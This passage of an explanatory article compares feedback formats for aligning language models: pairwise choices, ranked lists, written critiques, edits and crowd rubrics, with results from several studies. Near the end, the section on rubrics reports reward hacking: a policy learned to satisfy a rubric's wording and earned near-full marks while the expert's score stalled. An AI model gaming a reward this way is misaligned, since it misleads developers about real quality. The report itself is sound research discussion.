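With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With three responses scored 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the first has a 67% chance of being picked. The second then has a 73% chance of being picked over the third, so the chance of that complete ranking is 67% × 73%, or 49%. Training raises the probability of the rankings that annotators gave. A developer can also replace the scores with the policy's probabilities, as in DPO, because the sum over all possible responses, which is too large to compute, cancels here too.

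Ratings by attribute let a reward model predict a separate score for each attribute instead of one overall score. The developer decides how to weigh the scores and can change the weights later without collecting new data. But a five-point scale is too coarse to capture some preferences. Two responses may both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though people clearly prefer one of them, and converting the ratings into pairwise comparisons afterwards can't recover that preference.

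Marked passages help with credit assignment, the problem of identifying which parts of a response affected its score. With only a single score for the whole response, a model has to learn this from many examples. If annotators mark the faulty sentences or steps, a developer can train a reward model to recognize such faults and apply the penalty where they occur. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback formats, cites earlier experiments in which feedback on the separate steps of a solution helped models generalize better than feedback on the final answer alone.

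An edit gives the policy a better response to imitate. It also yields an unusually precise pair, since the edited version is preferred to the original and the two differ only where the annotator made changes. With email B, the two versions would differ only in the medical notes, so a reward model would have little else to learn from.

Written critiques are harder to use because training needs numbers or examples. A developer can have a model rewrite each response to address the critique and then fine-tune the policy on the rewrites, or train a reward model to write a critique before it gives a score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method that uses no scores. The policy first learns to produce responses that match a given piece of feedback, so "leaks medical information" leads to something like email B. It then writes new responses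 as if it had received praise, gets fresh feedback on them, and learns from those that weren't praised.

Rubrics usually become a weighted average. If s is 1 for each criterion a response meets and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight, the reward is

(sum of w × s) / (sum of w)

Email B earns 2 of 5 points, or 0.4. That may be too generous for an email that exposes children's medical records, so some developers give no reward unless the response meets every criterion. Others show an AI judge the full rubric and ask for one overall score. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based rewards, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the overall score worked better than adding up separate verdicts. Both methods use a rubric, so the result doesn't show whether rubrics work better than pairwise choices.

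### Ranked lists

Tang and Feng (2025) give the most detailed comparison of rankings with pairs in *Beyond Pairwise*. Their method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, trains a policy directly on an annotator's favorite from a set, or on the top few in order. They generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and ranked them with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators. For pairwise training, they kept only the best and worst of the five.

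Their strongest version also changed the assumption about how people choose, so that the chance of picking a response falls by a fixed factor for each better response in the set, however large the gaps in quality. If the factor is one half, the best of three responses is picked 57% of the time, the second 29% and the third 14%. The resulting loss adjusts the policy most on responses it scores about equally, whereas DPO adjusts it most on pairs it has badly wrong, some of which will be labeling errors.

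The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares the model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Arena-Hard does the same with 500 technical problems, but uses answers from an older version of GPT-4 for comparison.

| Training | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length | Arena-Hard wins, first judge | Arena-Hard wins, second judge |
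|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| New loss on pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| New loss on the best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% | 25.4% |
| New loss on the top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

On the first measure, the top-two version beat DPO by 12.8 points, but 8.5 of those points came from changing the loss while still training on pairs. Correcting for length reduced the total gain to 0.7 points, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers. The gain over DPO disappeared on Arena-Hard with a different AI judge.

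A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved more. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 23.3% with DPO to 29.6% with the top-two version, though its Arena-Hard result barely changed. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had a slightly lower length-corrected win rate with the top-two version than with DPO.

The rankings also supplied more text to learn from, since each covered five responses and each pair only two. A fairer baseline would let the pairwise method use all five. Tang and Feng tried this by splitting the top-two rankings into pairs, much as OpenAI had done with its annotators' rankings for InstructGPT, and training on the pairs with DPO. The length-corrected win rate fell to 33.0%, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 3.5. This suggests that the way a developer trains on rankings matters at least as much as having them.

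Ranking more of the responses didn't reliably help. Training on the top three or four of the five gave slightly lower AlpacaEval results than training on the top two. Tang and Feng suggest that lower places are harder to judge and so add noise, and that annotators might find it easier to list a few favorites than to rank all five. That is plausible, but the rankings here came from a reward model, which can rank five responses quickly and without fatigue, so a test with people could give different results.

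### Written reasons

Written reasons look more promising, especially when experts' time is scarce. In an early study, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained models to respond to written feedback. Their method matched PPO on summarization with 20% of the samples and outperformed it at reducing toxic output.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks where an expert can judge responses well but has time to judge only a few. In one task, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for alignment research. A larger Claude model served as the expert and gave each response a written assessment and a score.

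The researchers trained each policy against a weaker reward model based on the same model as the policy. They periodically collected new assessments of the policy's latest responses and updated the reward model. They measured success against a policy trained directly on roughly 100,000 expert scores. For stories, direct training raised the expert's score by 39 points, so a method that raised it by 19.5 would recover half the gap.

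| How the reward model used the expert's assessments | Stories: share of gap recovered | Research plans: share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| As a rubric in its instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| As text to learn from, with little data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| As text to learn from, with more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

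The researchers also trained a reward model for the stories on the expert's scores alone, using as many assessments as in the largest written-feedback run. Training over-optimized against this model within 200 steps of each update. The reward model trained on the written assessments was much more robust, with 800 steps between updates. In a smaller test, written assessments worked as well without the scores as with them, so most of the useful information seems to have been in the text.

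But one reward model also reasoned in writing before giving a score, while the other produced a number directly, so some of the extra robustness may have come from the reasoning. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, had no pairwise baseline, and used the expert's own score as the final test. A human expert might write less, or less consistently, than a language model.

*PrivacyAlign* made greater use of human reasons. Its annotators explained their choices and their labels for leaks and omissions. The researchers trained one reward model on the choices and leak labels. The other was an AI judge that they left untrained. Whenever it compared new responses to a prompt, it was given everything people had written about the two original responses to that prompt.

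The table shows the share of each trained model's responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

| Model | Before training | Reward model trained on choices and leak labels | Judge shown all the annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge was the same model as the policy before training. When it compared responses without the human annotations, training on its judgments made the policy worse.

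It is less clear that the written reasons made the difference. The reward model never learned from the omission labels, which the researchers thought were too rare to be useful, but the judge could see them. Models trained with the judge omitted something important 8 to 11 percentage points less often than those trained with the reward model. Training with the judge gave worse results on leaks for two of the three models. The judge's advantage may therefore come from the yes-or-no omission labels. Showing the judge every annotation except the written reasons would separate the two explanations.

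The final test counted leaks and omissions, so it depends less on pairwise choice than a win rate does. But the two AI judges doing the counting also read human annotations for each test prompt. Reading these annotations raised AI judges' average agreement on leaks from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71, but it could also favor a model trained by a judge that had read the same kind of notes. The trained models improved on two outside benchmarks. On one, Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, while its helpfulness rose slightly. The researchers didn't report results there for the reward model trained on choices and leak labels.

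### Rubrics from a crowd

A rubric can also record what a group of people want, even if no one trains a model on it. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank sets of four responses to contentious prompts. Participants then rated six possible criteria from −10 (the response should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

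The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the response avoids religious commentary, and another is that it explains the Islamic context. To score a response, the researchers multiply the average rating of each criterion it meets by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion, then add the results and divide by the highest possible total. A criterion that 16 people rated at 8 on average counts twice as much as one that a single person rated at 8.

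A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria. It is easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants. Choosing criteria by their ratings is another way of counting votes, and it can leave out minority views just as a pooled reward model can.

To test the scores, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the participants' combined ranking more often, on about three-quarters of the pairs. The short rubrics did as well as the full ones.

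Random guessing would score 50%, but a reward model trained on the participants' original rankings would be a more useful baseline. Without that baseline, the study can't show that criteria predict people's choices better than their earlier choices do. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the rubrics, and their final test used pairwise comparisons taken from rankings.

Like other written standards, *CoVal*'s criteria have the advantage that people can argue with them. When a parent asked for help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay, GPT-5's thinking version met all four criteria and its chat version met two. One criterion the chat version missed was encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't insist on this can remove the criterion and check whether the ranking changes.

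A policy can still exploit a readable rubric. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* warns that a fixed rubric becomes easier to game as the policy changes, because the policy can learn to satisfy the wording without doing what its writers wanted. This happened in Ye and Benton's story experiment. The first rubric helped, but after later updates the policy earned nearly full marks from the reward model while the expert's score stopped rising. For research plans, revising the rubric did no better than giving the reward model its original instructions. Updating rubrics during training may help, but it takes more resources and can make training less stable.

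### How much a choice already contains

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* provides the best recent evidence for pairwise choice. It reanalyzes human annotations from HelpSteer3, a dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The dataset has more than 40,000 samples covering general conversation, science, code and several languages. For each pair of responses, several annotators chose one, scored how strongly they preferred it, and wrote comments.

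The analysis asks how well one annotator's feedback predicts the majority's choice. It measures the answer in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip:

information = uncertainty before seeing the feedback − uncertainty after seeing it

Suppose the majority prefers each of two responses half the time, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. If one annotator's choice matches the majority 90% of the time, knowing that choice reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so it provides 0.53 bits of information. The researchers estimated these quantities by training a simple classifier on nine-tenths of the data and testing it on the rest, repeating this ten times. They first gave the classifier only the choice, then added the score, and finally added the comments, which another model had converted into lists of 384 numbers.

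The choice supplied most of the information, and the score and comments added only a little. This supports collecting choices alone when a developer wants to know which response people generally prefer, since comments take much longer to write.

The comments did convey how strong an annotator's preference was, supplying another 0.89 bits about it once the classifier knew the annotator's choice. The figure ranged from 0.72 for code to 0.86 for general conversation, and it fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the comments among annotators. Some of this information may simply repeat the score, as when an annotator writes "slightly better".

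The researchers also checked whether the comments pointed toward the better response. They took the difference between the comments on the preferred and rejected responses and compared its direction with that of the difference between the responses. The average similarity was 0.07, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction, compared with almost exactly 0 for shuffled comments. Similarity was highest for code, at 0.10, and lowest for the multilingual data, at 0.03.

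The survey also says that comments help explain why annotators disagree, but its calculation doesn't test this because it predicted disagreement from the text of the two responses, without the comments. That text explained 10.4% of the variation in disagreement overall and only 1.5% for code.

The main result favors choices over comments in two ways. First, the annotator's own choice is one of the votes that make up the majority, so it helps predict the majority even if it involves no judgment. If three people flip coins, each person's flip matches the majority 75% of the time, which gives 0.19 bits of information about the majority. Second, the classifier can use a choice perfectly but receives only a rough numerical summary of a comment.

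A more basic limit is that the majority's two-way choice contains at most one bit of information. Once an annotator's choice has supplied most of that bit, a comment can't add much, however useful it is. In the ration example, knowing that an annotator chose email A is enough to predict the majority perfectly, but it doesn't show that the fault in email B lies in the medical notes or that deleting them would fix it. A developer needs the marked passage or the critique to find that error, and the edit to get a corrected email.

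The survey similarly concludes that choices are efficient for learning the general direction of people's preferences, but that more specific aims, such as finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, need more specific feedback. It also notes that developers often collect detailed feedback, then reduce it to pairs or a single score for training. They then test the model with an overall win rate, which would miss a specific improvement anyway.

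### What a fair test would hold equal

The studies differ in who gave the feedback, what it cost and how the researchers judged the result.

| Study | Source of feedback | Cost of feedback | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Feng | A reward model | No human labels | Pairwise, by AI judges |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 599 people | £10 an hour | Leaks and omissions, counted by AI judges |
| Ye and Benton | A larger language model | Counted in assessments, not money | The same model's score |
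| *CoVal* | About 1,000 people | Not stated | Pairwise, by people; no model trained |

A fair test would randomly assign people from one pool to the different formats and give everyone the same prompts, responses, guidelines and fact-checking tools. It would also give each format the same number of paid hours, rather than the same number of labels. Suppose a choice takes two minutes and a critique takes ten. A hundred hours would then produce 3,000 choices or 600 critiques, so each critique would have to improve the model as much as five choices. Stating what an improvement is worth would need a much smaller gain per label, since Whitfill and Slocum's annotators said it added no more than about a tenth to their time.

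One further group should write critiques, but the developer should train only on the group's choices. Explaining a choice may make people read more carefully, which would improve their choices. If this group's model did as well as the one trained on the critiques, the benefit of asking for critiques would come from the extra care, and the developer wouldn't need a way to train on text.

The training would have to match too. Each method should start from the same model, use the same computing budget and be tuned with equal effort. Where possible, the reward models should work the same way, so that one doesn't reason before scoring while another only outputs a number. The labels also have to be good enough for a difference to show, because careless annotation would make every format look equally bad.

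Choosing the outcome measure is the hardest part of testing whether richer feedback trains better models. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that evaluating a model in the same feedback format used to train it favors that format, and rubric scores would probably favor rubric training too. A neutral test would measure what happens when someone uses the response, such as whether a program passes tests that weren't used in training, whether the cited sources exist, or whether a person following the instructions gets the printer to work. The results should be reported separately for each kind of task, since critiques might be worth collecting for debugging a program but not for choosing between two birthday poems.
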